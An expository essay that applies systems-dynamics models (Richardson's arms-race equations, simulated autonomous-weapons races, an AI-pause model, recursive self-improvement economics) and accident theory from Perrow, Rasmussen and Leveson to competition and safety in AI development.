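Systems modellers call the structure behind Richardson's equations the escalation archetype, an archetype being a pattern of loops that recurs in many fields. Written as a chain of causes, it runs:

When A's capability rises, B feels more threatened and builds more. B's capability then rises, so A feels more threatened and builds more, which raises A's capability further.

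Each rival's half of the chain looks like a balancing loop, but the whole chain is reinforcing, as with the crossed heater controls in the two bedrooms. Cost adds a real balancing loop on each side, because more arms bring more expense and therefore less building. When *ab* > *kl*, the cost loops are stronger than the escalation loop.

Delay can upset even a race that would otherwise settle. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) have each side respond to both sides' arms as they stood some time earlier. If *D* stands for *ab* − *kl*, the balance fails once the delay exceeds

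π/(4*D*) × [(*a* + *b*) − √((*a* + *b*)² − 4*D*)].

When *a* and *b* are 1 and *k* and *l* are 0.8, the limit is about 0.87 years. Without a delay, this race settles at 5.

The gap between the rivals becomes unstable first. Suppose A has been one unit ahead for longer than the delay. Both sides correct the gap and keep correcting it after it has closed, because they are still looking at old figures. With a delay of half a year, A falls 0.4 units behind, and the swings then die out. With a delay of a year, A falls 1.3 units behind, later moves 1.6 ahead, and the swings keep growing. To an outsider, these growing swings would look like a fierce contest for the lead, though neither side wants more than it did before.

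In Faria and Martynyuk's equations, each side is as slow to register its own arms as its rival's. They conclude that beyond a certain reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it, which is too strong because it depends on that assumption. If each side felt its own costs immediately and only learned of its rival's arms late, this particular race would settle however long the delay. Delays in a side's own programme are realistic, though. A firm may receive a data centre two years after ordering it, when the rival's lead that prompted the order has gone. The firm can avoid much of the overshoot by counting what it has already ordered.

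A weaker reaction, unlike a delayed one, makes the race less prone to instability. If both sides respond half as strongly, with *a* at 0.5 and *k* at 0.4, the race still settles at a fixed level, and the longest delay at which it does so doubles to about 1.75 years. Rivals with poor information about each other therefore do better to respond gradually.

### A simulated race for autonomous weapons

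Laura Wilmes built a much more detailed model with TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) describes a 30-year rivalry between two fictional nations. One, the hegemon, starts with the larger economy, better technology and more autonomous systems, such as drones. The other, a rising nation, is poorer but grows faster.

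One model builds on a 1984 system dynamics version of Richardson's equations and gives each nation three linked parts. The first tracks national income and the budget for autonomous systems. The second tracks those systems from development through service to retirement. The third covers technology, which depends on AI, skilled scientists and components such as chips and sensors. Each nation estimates its rival's strength, with an error of around 25% in either direction, and orders enough new systems to reach the margin of superiority it wants.

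Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times with different starting values. They counted a run as an arms race if either nation's defence spending rose by more than 50% within five years. About 40% of the runs met that test, although the paper's abstract says that most did. In about 79% of those races, both nations' spending surged. Races were more common when the nations reacted quickly to each other and when they misjudged each other badly. Races intensified when the rising nation's systems approached or overtook the hegemon's in quality.

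The winner is the nation whose fleet is stronger after 30 years, measured by both the number of systems and their effectiveness. The table compares three policies with no policy. The last column combines the others to give the hegemon's chance of winning any run, whether or not a race occurs.

| Policy | Runs with a race | Hegemon wins if there is a race | Hegemon wins if there is no race | Hegemon wins overall |
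|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| Both cap the autonomy of their weapons | 29% | 12% | 49% | 38% |
| Hegemon obstructs its rival | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Both obstruct each other | 0% | – | 97% | 97% |

The cap limits both nations to level five on a ten-level autonomy scale, at which a system carries out its own suggestion only after a human approves it. Wilmes and van Waas consider the result undesirable for the hegemon because it wins a smaller share of the races. But there are fewer races, so its overall chance of finishing ahead barely changes, and the share of all runs in which it loses a race falls from about 30% to 26%. A hegemon that wanted to avoid racing could reasonably accept the cap. The cap might be hard to enforce, since autonomy can't be counted the way missiles can.

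Obstruction means cutting off the rival's funding, scientists and components. It works very well in the simulation, partly because the model leaves out its cost, its chance of failure and any damage to trade. The model also omits war, so a simulated nation can sabotage its rival's weapons programme for decades without starting one. It therefore can't show whether mutual sabotage would stay short of war, which is the main question about such sabotage in the deterrence debate.

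*Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023) advises the stronger nation to stay out of a race because the stronger nation usually loses. But racing may not cause the loss. A fast-growing rival makes a race more likely and would also be harder to beat without one, so avoiding the race wouldn't necessarily preserve the stronger nation's lead.

The hegemon's ethical standards also put it at a disadvantage. The model represents them as more operators for each system and longer training, which cost money and bring no benefit. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that a nation whose standards badly hurt its chances might reconsider them. But a model that included accidents or attacks on the wrong target could give human control some military value, which might change this advice.

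The two nations' actions also have no effect on how fast AI advances in the simulation. That may be reasonable for drones that rely on civilian technology, but it makes the model poorly suited to studying the race for AGI, in which competition is supposed to speed up AI progress.

### Modelling an AI pause

In 2026 a research team posted a system dynamics model of an AI pause to an online forum. The team used it to examine whether political pressure could slow AI development in time, and included rivalry between states mainly as an argument against regulation.

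The model has three layers. The base layer is the technical and commercial forces that drive AI development. The middle layer is perception, which covers the harm people already see and the harm they expect. The top layer is the political response, where activists, industry and public concern together determine how much regulation there is. Regulation then affects the base layer, creating a feedback loop.

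Four sets of loops connect the layers:

- Better AI attracts investment and helps researchers build still better AI.
- Better AI also helps safety researchers, but their work competes with capability work for resources.
- Harm causes public anger, which leads to regulation and slows development.
- Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, while companies that profit from AI pay for lobbying that obstructs it.

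The team's main finding is that every step between an AI incident and a new rule weakens and delays concern. If each of five steps passes on 70% of the concern, about 17% remains at the end. A step can also amplify concern, for example if the public overreacts or a politician acts before voters demand it. The team thinks such amplification may matter even more than shortening the path.

A smaller model gives a condition for stopping a self-reinforcing process. In one version, *G* is the gap between AI capability and the controls on it. Capability grows at *rG* and controls grow at *cG*, so the gap changes at (*r* − *c*)*G* and stops growing only if *c* is at least *r*. For example, if the gap starts at 1 and *r* is 0.5 a year, *c* must be at least 0.5 a year to keep the gap from growing.

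| *c*, the strength of the response | What happens to capability |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | grows exponentially |
| 0.5 | grows by 0.5 every year |
| 0.6 | levels off after gaining 5 |
| 0.75 | levels off after gaining 2 |

As in Richardson's equations, the result depends on which of two reactions is stronger, and the starting point affects only the scale and timing. But the smaller model has no delay. If regulators responded to an earlier gap instead of the current one, a *c* of 0.75 would be enough only with a delay of less than about a year and a half. Weaker regulation could therefore succeed where stronger regulation fails, provided it responds sooner.

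The team put every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 for AI capability meaning full AGI, and did not fit the model to historical data. It reconsidered the model's logic whenever the output seemed implausible, so the results can't confirm the team's sense of what is plausible. The team also postponed the usual check of whether the results hold when the numbers change.

### Where small changes matter most

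Donella Meadows popularised the search for leverage points, which she defines as places in a system "where a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything". She ranked physical stocks and flows low on her list, followed in rising order by balancing loops, reinforcing loops, information flows, rules, the system's power to reorganise itself, its goals and the mindset behind those goals.

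In Richardson's equations, changes to *k* and *l*, the reactions that drive the reinforcing loop, have the largest effect, especially near the point where the race runs away. Cutting *k* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the final level of arms, while cutting it from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the level by only a fifth. Goals matter too. If the rivals that each want a 10% lead accepted being 10% behind, the factor of 1.21 would fall to 0.81 and the race would settle. Governments that say they must win would be hard to persuade to accept this.

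Wilmes and van Waas find that changing the rival's supply of money, scientists and components has the largest effect, although this kind of change is near the bottom of Meadows's ranking of leverage points. They also suggest that a third party could calm the two nations so that each responds more slowly. The paper on the pause model instead ranks transparency and the speed of response to incidents among the strongest levers, and suggests that even a modest disclosure law could matter if it helped a government react sooner.

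One simulation implies that rivals should respond to each other more slowly, and the other that regulators should respond to danger more quickly. These recommendations are consistent because faster reactions between rivals strengthen a reinforcing loop, while faster reactions by regulators strengthen a balancing loop.

### Guessed numbers and thinking actors

Critics of system dynamics object that the numbers are often guesses. Wilmes and van Waas took budgets and national incomes from real data but estimated delays, training times and weapon lifetimes. They adjusted the curve for technical progress until its results looked acceptable. Some runs produced absurd levels of defence spending.

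They reply that the model is meant to show the conditions under which races occur, not to predict one, and that testing wide ranges of values is better than trusting a single guess. This is a fair defence of the patterns they found, such as the danger of quick reactions, but the 40% figure isn't the probability of an arms race, because it depends on the ranges they chose. In Richardson's symmetric case with *a* = 1, for example, half of the runs would escalate without limit if a modeller drew *k* evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, but only a sixth would if the range were 0.5 to 1.1.

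The pause model's builders respond to a related complaint, that precise numbers make vague ideas look settled. They say that building the model made them less certain, because they had to spell out assumptions they had never examined. They consider the diagram of causes the main product and use the output mostly to check the diagram's consistency. On that view, the model is a way to organise an argument and can't be evidence that a pause would succeed or fail.

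The other common objection is that governments and firms look ahead. Richardson conceded this, and Smith quotes his remark that the equations merely describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". His defence was that large groups behave more regularly than individuals. He thought it instructive to treat them as if they followed fixed laws, provided everyone remembered that this was "a caricature", as he put it in 1951. That defence is less convincing for AI, where a few executives and officials make many of the important decisions.

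Economists responded by adding foresight to the model. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) modeled countries that divide their resources between weapons and other uses while considering how a nuclear war might go. They still found a level of arms at which the race would settle. Intriligator later derived equations like Richardson's from the best strategies in a nuclear war, so calculating players can sometimes behave as if they followed a simple rule.

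However, the rule may change with circumstances. In *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, Dunne and Smith (2007) argue that the strength of each side's reaction is unlikely to stay constant, and find that the evidence largely supports this. New technology can also change the form of the equations. Brito and Intriligator argued in 1999 that Richardson's approach fails when arms have increasing returns, meaning that each addition makes the next more valuable, because the race can then have several equilibria. An arms agreement might move the rivals from a high equilibrium to a low one, where neither would need to keep adding arms. Increasing returns could also help the leading side widen its lead, which would give the weaker side good reason to look for a different kind of weapon.

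## Self-reinforcing leads in AI research and revenue

In the game models, the value of being first is a fixed input, but its real size depends on what happens after one side gets ahead. If rivals catch up within months, the winner gains little beyond some extra revenue. If being ahead helps the winner extend its lead, rivals may never catch up, and fear of losing becomes a much better reason to race.

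Two reinforcing loops could make a lead grow. In the research loop, a lab uses its best AI to do AI research, so a better system helps it build the next one sooner. In the revenue loop, a better system attracts customers, and the lab spends the revenue on chips to build a still better system.

The loops can hurt the laggard more when labs compete for a limited supply of chips, customers or researchers. Systems modellers call this "success to the successful", because whatever the leader wins makes it stronger and leaves less for its rival. Suppose two labs get 60% and 40% of this year's chips, and each later year's supply is divided in proportion to the square of each lab's previous share. The leader's share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over the next three years. If the supply were divided in proportion to the previous shares themselves, the leader would stay at 60%.

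### When does a lead grow?

A reinforcing loop widens a lead only if the loop is strong enough. Suppose two labs start with capabilities of 1.25 and 1 and grow by the same rule. The table shows their capabilities after 0.6 units of time.

| Capability grows in proportion to | Leader | Laggard | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| its square root | 2.01 | 1.69 | 19% |
| itself | 2.28 | 1.82 | 25% |
| its square | 5 | 2.5 | 100% |

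Under the last rule, a lab that starts at *x* reaches *x*/(1 − *xt*) at time *t*. The leader's capability would become infinite at time 0.8, which can't happen, so something has to weaken the loop before then.

The laggard stays the same amount of time behind the leader under all three rules, because it follows the same path later. Under the last rule, the laggard reaches 1.25 at time 0.2 and 5 at time 0.8, both 0.2 after the leader. A steady four-month lag therefore doesn't prove that the gap in capability is stable.

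Several balancing forces work against a leader. Rivals can copy its product features and train their own models on its models' answers. Published papers, downloadable models and leaks spread its methods, and researchers who change jobs take what they know with them. The remaining problems also tend to be harder than the ones already solved, and the leader reaches them first. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot takes the low-hanging ones, so its early harvest is a poor guide to how much it will pick later.

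### Can the research loop sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It corresponds to faster-than-proportional growth, the only case in the table in which the lead widens.

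The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, even if AI takes over all the research. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, the loop can still fizzle out. What matters is the product of three terms, which has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability from better algorithms)

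The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. A lab's algorithms are twice as efficient if they reach the same capability with half the training compute. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first term, the return to research, to 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They put the third term at about 6.5 on this scale.

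The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The best available estimate of the productivity gain per point is lower than 15%. When Anthropic released its coding agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff have since reported that a third model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have produced more than a ninefold gain.

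At 9%, the product of the three terms is about 0.6, so each round of responses is smaller than the last, as in Richardson's equations when a race settles. The loop would eventually more than double the effect of adding researchers and chips, but progress would still slow if labs stopped adding them.

This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, and each gives a different threshold when put into their formula.

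| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain per point needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The 10-fold estimate covers the whole training process, while the 3-fold estimate covers only its first stage. If the 10-fold estimate is right, 9% is already enough.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year of rapid change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

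But they consider the fourfold figure very likely to be an overestimate. Faster engineers also speed up only part of the work, because even an AI that writes code instantly has to wait for experiments to finish. Researchers' pay has been about a third of the cost of developing a model, and most of the computing power goes to experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training of its products.

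Progress could also come in a temporary spurt. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that stage cuts total compute by 45%, but even eliminating the stage would cut it by only 50%. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely at first in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A lab might then get far ahead on algorithms without a similar gain in scientific judgement or economic value. A government or firm with only this kind of narrow lead might get much less power from it than the race models assume.

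### What the labs report

Anthropic's staff used to write all their code by hand, then began using chatbots for short snippets, and now use agents that write entire files, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the coding agent's preview release. Anthropic also says that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its comparison of research decisions, Claude did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

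OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

Both companies reported all of these figures themselves, and both benefit if investors believe their research is accelerating. Most of the figures also measure activity rather than progress. Writing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily lead to eight times as many discoveries, and a lab can spend heavily on agents before it knows how much they help. The OpenAI figures do show that the company considers the agents worth a fast-growing share of a scarce resource.

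Outside measurements suggest smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, though these figures are also self-reported. Epoch AI examined contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the share of working days on which contributors merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to 8%.

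METR also tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each further 1% costing roughly $2,500 in labour. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay for a speedup of about 4% at the human rate. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the agents have made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because people had already found most of the easy improvements, but a lab that wants to stay ahead faces the same difficulty.

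### Revenue and chips

Cunningham and colleagues include the revenue loop in a fuller version of their condition but haven't yet estimated it. They put AI firms' revenue growth at around threefold a year, with Anthropic as an outlier. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the capabilities index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. By a rough calculation, each point therefore goes with about 7% or 8% more revenue.

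If labs spend this money on training chips in the same proportion, the revenue loop has a strength of about 0.5. Adding the research loop's 0.6 gives a total just over 1, so the two loops together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Both numbers are probably too high, because revenue also grows as more people discover what existing models can do, and the 0.6 relies on the fourfold productivity figure. But the total is close enough to 1 that testing only the research loop could wrongly suggest that the acceleration can't sustain itself.

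The revenue loop is slower than the research loop because a lab has to find customers and then wait for data centres. Local opposition to data centres is another obstacle, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Labs pay for most of their spending with outside investment, not current revenue, so the feedback loop depends largely on investors' expectations. Those expectations could strengthen a leader long before its revenue can cover the next data centre. They could also help a lab that is behind, since it can keep buying chips despite poor sales as long as investors expect it to catch up.

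Companies worldwide spent $102.6 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, a yearly rate of about $410 billion, or 0.4% of world output. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Neither figure measures the gap between the leader and its rivals, which grows only if the leader adds capacity faster than they do.

### Decisive economic advantage

The figure for cloud spending comes from *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of how these loops could affect whole economies. Sytsma models a leading and a following bloc after the arrival of AGI, which he assumes can replace human labour in any job. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage if its lead is self-reinforcing, so that no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time. The term describes relative wealth and doesn't imply that the leader could or would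 use that wealth to coerce anyone.

Sytsma tracks the gaps between the blocs in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Some versions add a gap in other capital. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI. The extra income pays for more hardware. But imitation and the spread of technology tend to close each gap.

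When hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends on a comparison much like Richardson's. Let *β* be the strength with which wider use improves the technology, and *ρ* the strength with which better technology widens use. If imitation closes the technology gap at a rate *u* and the gap in use at a rate *v*, the lead grows when

*βρ* > *uv*.

Suppose *u* and *v* are both 0.2 a year. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, equal gaps shrink by about 10% a year, and if they are both 0.3, the gaps grow by about 10% a year. Gaps are differences in logarithms, so doubling a gap takes the leader from 1.5 times the follower's level to 2.25 times.

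A hardware shortage slows the leader, which can't use its AI more widely until it gets more chips. But the leader can also afford more chips. Suppose the technology and hardware gaps each close at a rate of 0.2, and a given income gap adds 5% of its size to the hardware gap each year. The lead then grows only if *β* is above 0.6. So a shortage can stop a moderately strong loop, but if the loop is very strong, hardware becomes a barrier for the follower.

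If better AI directly speeds up AI research enough to outweigh imitation, *u* becomes negative and the lead grows no matter how weak the other links are. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges and a head start of 3 to 24 months. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

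| Head start | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In another 20% to 24% of runs, the blocs converged. A longer head start barely changed that share, but it made extreme gaps more common. In the remaining runs, the lead was self-reinforcing in the model's sense but grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

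The high shares come mostly from the choice of ranges. Sytsma draws the technology gap's own growth rate evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 62% of the runs contain an intelligence explosion from the start. These runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme outcomes. That works out to about 78% of the runs with an explosion reaching a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. If an explosion had only a 10% chance and the rates within each group stayed the same, about 13% of all runs would reach that gap.

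Sytsma's upper limit of 0.5 rests on guesses that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress improves the technology as a whole, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. He presents the simulations as a map of possible conditions, not a forecast. He also notes that if imitation became stronger as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and runaway gaps would level off at a large size.

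The follower's options depend on which loop is operating. Sytsma tested two policies, starting when the leader was five times as rich as the follower. One denies the leader chips and other means of expansion, and the other limits how widely the leader's AI spreads in other countries. The table shows how often the strongest version of each policy prevented a 100-fold gap.

| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
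|---|---|---|
| Deny chips and expansion | 12% | 93% |
| Limit the spread of the leader's AI | 1% | 19% |

When the follower acted earlier, denial worked in about 25% of the explosion runs. This gives a worried follower a reason to act before it knows whether the leader's advantage will last. The same incentive makes early sabotage tempting in the deterrence models. The simulation leaves out retaliation, so it can't show whether acting early would leave the follower better off.

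### How long have leads lasted?

So far, no AI model has kept the lead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reported that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and early July 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

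These are leads by individual models, so a lab can overtake itself. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro and raised OpenAI's score from about 158 to 159. Firms have held the lead for longer. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, it was the first Anthropic model on top since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, according to ProPakistani. The margin was one point, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 156 to 167, so the lead may not have changed.

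The short leads are evidence against a strong success-to-the-successful pattern among the top few labs. GPT-4 led for a year and gave OpenAI more revenue, more users and a better research tool than any other lab had, but rivals still caught up. However, the research loop was very weak then, because AI contributed little to AI research until coding agents arrived. The record from 2023 and 2024 is therefore better evidence about imitation and investment than about what will happen to leads once AI does much of the research.

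The leading labs could also be pulling away from everyone else while trading places among themselves. Models that anyone can download are a useful test because many of the firms trying to catch up make them. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best of these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months.

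That increase is too small to establish a trend, but the gap in scores can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Before April 2024 the best score rose by about 8 points a year, so a three-month lag meant a gap of about 2 points. At the later pace of 15 points a year, the same lag means a gap of almost 4 points.

The lag is also a rough guide to the race between states. In April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, a model anyone can download. It scored about 152, within 8 points of the best American model that month. A four-month lag is shorter than most of the head starts in Sytsma's simulations, though those begin only once AGI exists.

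These comparisons leave out models that labs use only internally. OpenAI researchers' spending on AI began to climb steeply in late July 2026, and Willison's best guess is that they had gained access to the model the company later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI was using the model to speed up its own research for weeks before the public could try it, and no public ranking would have shown its lead during that time.

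## Accidents and cascades in complex systems under competitive pressure

When AI speeds up AI research, people have less time to notice that something has gone wrong. The branch of systems theory that studies failure grew out of accidents in nuclear plants, ships and spacecraft. Its researchers try to explain how competent people who want to be safe can still cause a disaster together. In most game models of the AI race, by contrast, developers know roughly how much danger they are accepting.

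### Normal accidents

In 1979 more than half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things had failed, three of which had failed before and one of which was a new safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this case and summarizes that theory in *Accidents, Normal*.

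Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | assembly line | dam |
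| **Complex interactions** | university | nuclear plant |

Designers can't check every combination of failures. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. Perrow calls an accident "normal" if it follows from the way the system is built, even if it is very rare.

Normal accidents can happen without any competition, but pressure to produce more makes small failures more common and gives them more chances to combine. If competition doubled the rate of every small failure, four independent failures would coincide sixteen times as often. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity and can encourage people to take risks. Perrow would rather simplify dangerous systems, add slack, make them smaller or, in the worst cases, abandon them.

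An AI lab loosens the coupling when it releases a model in stages and keeps the ability to withdraw it. It tightens the coupling when it lets AI agents act on other organisations' computers faster than its staff can follow.

Perrow's classification doesn't fit the accident record well. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that he puts aircraft in his most dangerous category although airlines have very few accidents, and ranks mining lower although it has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he may have judged how complex some systems were partly by how often they failed, which would make the argument circular. Engineers can also reduce coupling. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake.

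### Drift towards the edge

Perrow did not count the Chernobyl explosion or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as normal accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, tried to explain why organisations make such mistakes. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures an organisation moving within a space that has three boundaries.

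| Boundary | What happens beyond it | What pushes the organisation away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic failure | the organisation can't pay its way | managers demand more efficiency |
| Unacceptable workload | staff can't keep up | staff look for easier ways to work |
| Acceptable performance | an error or accident may follow | safety campaigns, while they last |

People constantly vary how they work, and Rasmussen compares these small changes to the random movements of molecules in a gas. Pressure from managers and the wish to save effort give the changes a direction. Together they push the organisation away from the boundaries of economic failure and unacceptable workload, and towards the boundary of safe operation.

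Managers soon notice a budget overrun, and staff feel overwork the same day. The limit of safe operation is much harder to see because dangerous systems have several layers of defence, and one layer can weaken without any visible change.

Suppose a ferry has an accident only if four independent checks all fail. A different department runs each check, and each check fails on one voyage in a hundred, so all four fail together on one voyage in 100 million. If one department saves time with a quicker check that fails on one voyage in ten, the risk of an accident is still only one in 10 million. Once the other three departments do the same, it is one in 10,000. No department has made a reckless decision, but a fleet that makes 10,000 voyages a year can now expect about one accident a year.

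Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Different people had decided on the ship's design, berths, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable. Each was trying to save money or time in their own area, and none could easily see how their decisions would combine.

A clean record can make the drift harder to notice. *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If each flight had carried a one-in-fifty risk of disaster, there would still have been a 62% chance of completing the first 24 safely. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. On the night before the launch, they argued that cold weather could make the seals fail, and managers overruled them.

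The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply her idea to the leading AI labs. They describe four causes:

- Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof to those who urge caution.
- Past success passes for evidence of safety.
- Divisions within the organisation keep warnings from the people who could act on them.
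- Outside overseers come to depend on the organisation they oversee.

A lab might test each new model for 60 days and, before every release, find a sensible way to cut testing by 10%, such as by reusing earlier results or dropping a test that no model has ever failed. After eight releases it would test for 26 days, although nobody had proposed cutting the time by more than half. The models would also have become more capable, so the edge of safe operation may have moved closer. If rival labs treated 26 days as the new normal, their own cuts would put pressure on the first lab to go further, forming a reinforcing loop.

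Rasmussen doubts that a wider safety margin will last, because people use it up. Some studies have found that drivers with anti-lock brakes do this. Safety campaigns counter the drift toward unsafe operation only while they last. He prefers to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near it. That would be difficult for AI because nobody can yet measure where the boundary is.

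He also matches safety methods to the size of the accident. Companies can learn about small accidents by counting them, and about plane crashes by studying the latest one. A nuclear meltdown is too destructive to learn from in this way, so engineers have to predict how it could happen. The same applies to an AI catastrophe, but prediction works best for systems with a stable, well-understood structure, which today's AI models lack.

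### Safety as a control problem

Leveson and colleagues argue that an accident can happen without any component failing. The *Mars Polar Lander* crashed in 1999, probably because its software mistook the normal signal from its unfolding legs for a landing and shut off the engines. The legs, engines and software all did what their specifications required. The danger came from how the parts interacted, so testing each part separately would not have revealed it.

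Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Engineers first decide what must never happen, such as two aircraft coming too close together. They then check whether every level of the system, from the machine up to the legislature, can enforce that rule on the level below and get accurate reports back. Each person in charge relies on a mental picture of what is happening, and accidents often follow when that picture is wrong. A board that approved an AI model based on tests of an earlier version would be acting on outdated information, like a thermostat with a slow sensor.

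Engineers can also use this approach to test whether rushing saves time. Leveson's team simulated the management of NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Attempts to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2% because engineers had to redo so much work. They also made the design much less safe. Emphasising safety early improved both the schedule and the budget.

If AI development worked the same way, the trade-off between speed and safety would be much weaker than in the contest models. But NASA has to fix its mistakes because a spacecraft is useless until it works, whereas an AI firm can sell a model with hidden dangers.

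### Organisations that avoid accidents

In reply to Perrow, researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that run dangerous systems, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. People in them think constantly about what could fail, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to experience. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing.

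This shows that Perrow's pessimism can go too far, but the researchers chose organisations that already had good records, and a careless organisation might have had some of the same habits. The organisations they studied also understood their technology almost completely, changed it slowly and, in peacetime, had few goals that conflicted with safety. Leveson and colleagues think a strict US Navy programme to stop submarines from flooding succeeded partly because the Navy can't go out of business. Leading AI labs change their technology quickly, don't fully understand it and compete for customers.

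Giving any employee the power to stop work may also be harder in an AI lab. A sailor on an aircraft carrier can safely stop a landing because the aircraft can usually try again. Stopping a training run is also safe, but the lab may lose its lead. Withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on could do harm.

Writers on AI have recommended high-reliability methods since at least 2018, when *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* argued that people and AI in dangerous settings must work together as a high-reliability organisation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also recommends these methods but warns that they are "not a panacea", because AI brings new kinds of accident.

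### Cascades and the timing of regulation

A failure can spread far beyond the firm that caused it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) treats AI and the society around it as one complex system, in which small changes can have large and unpredictable effects.

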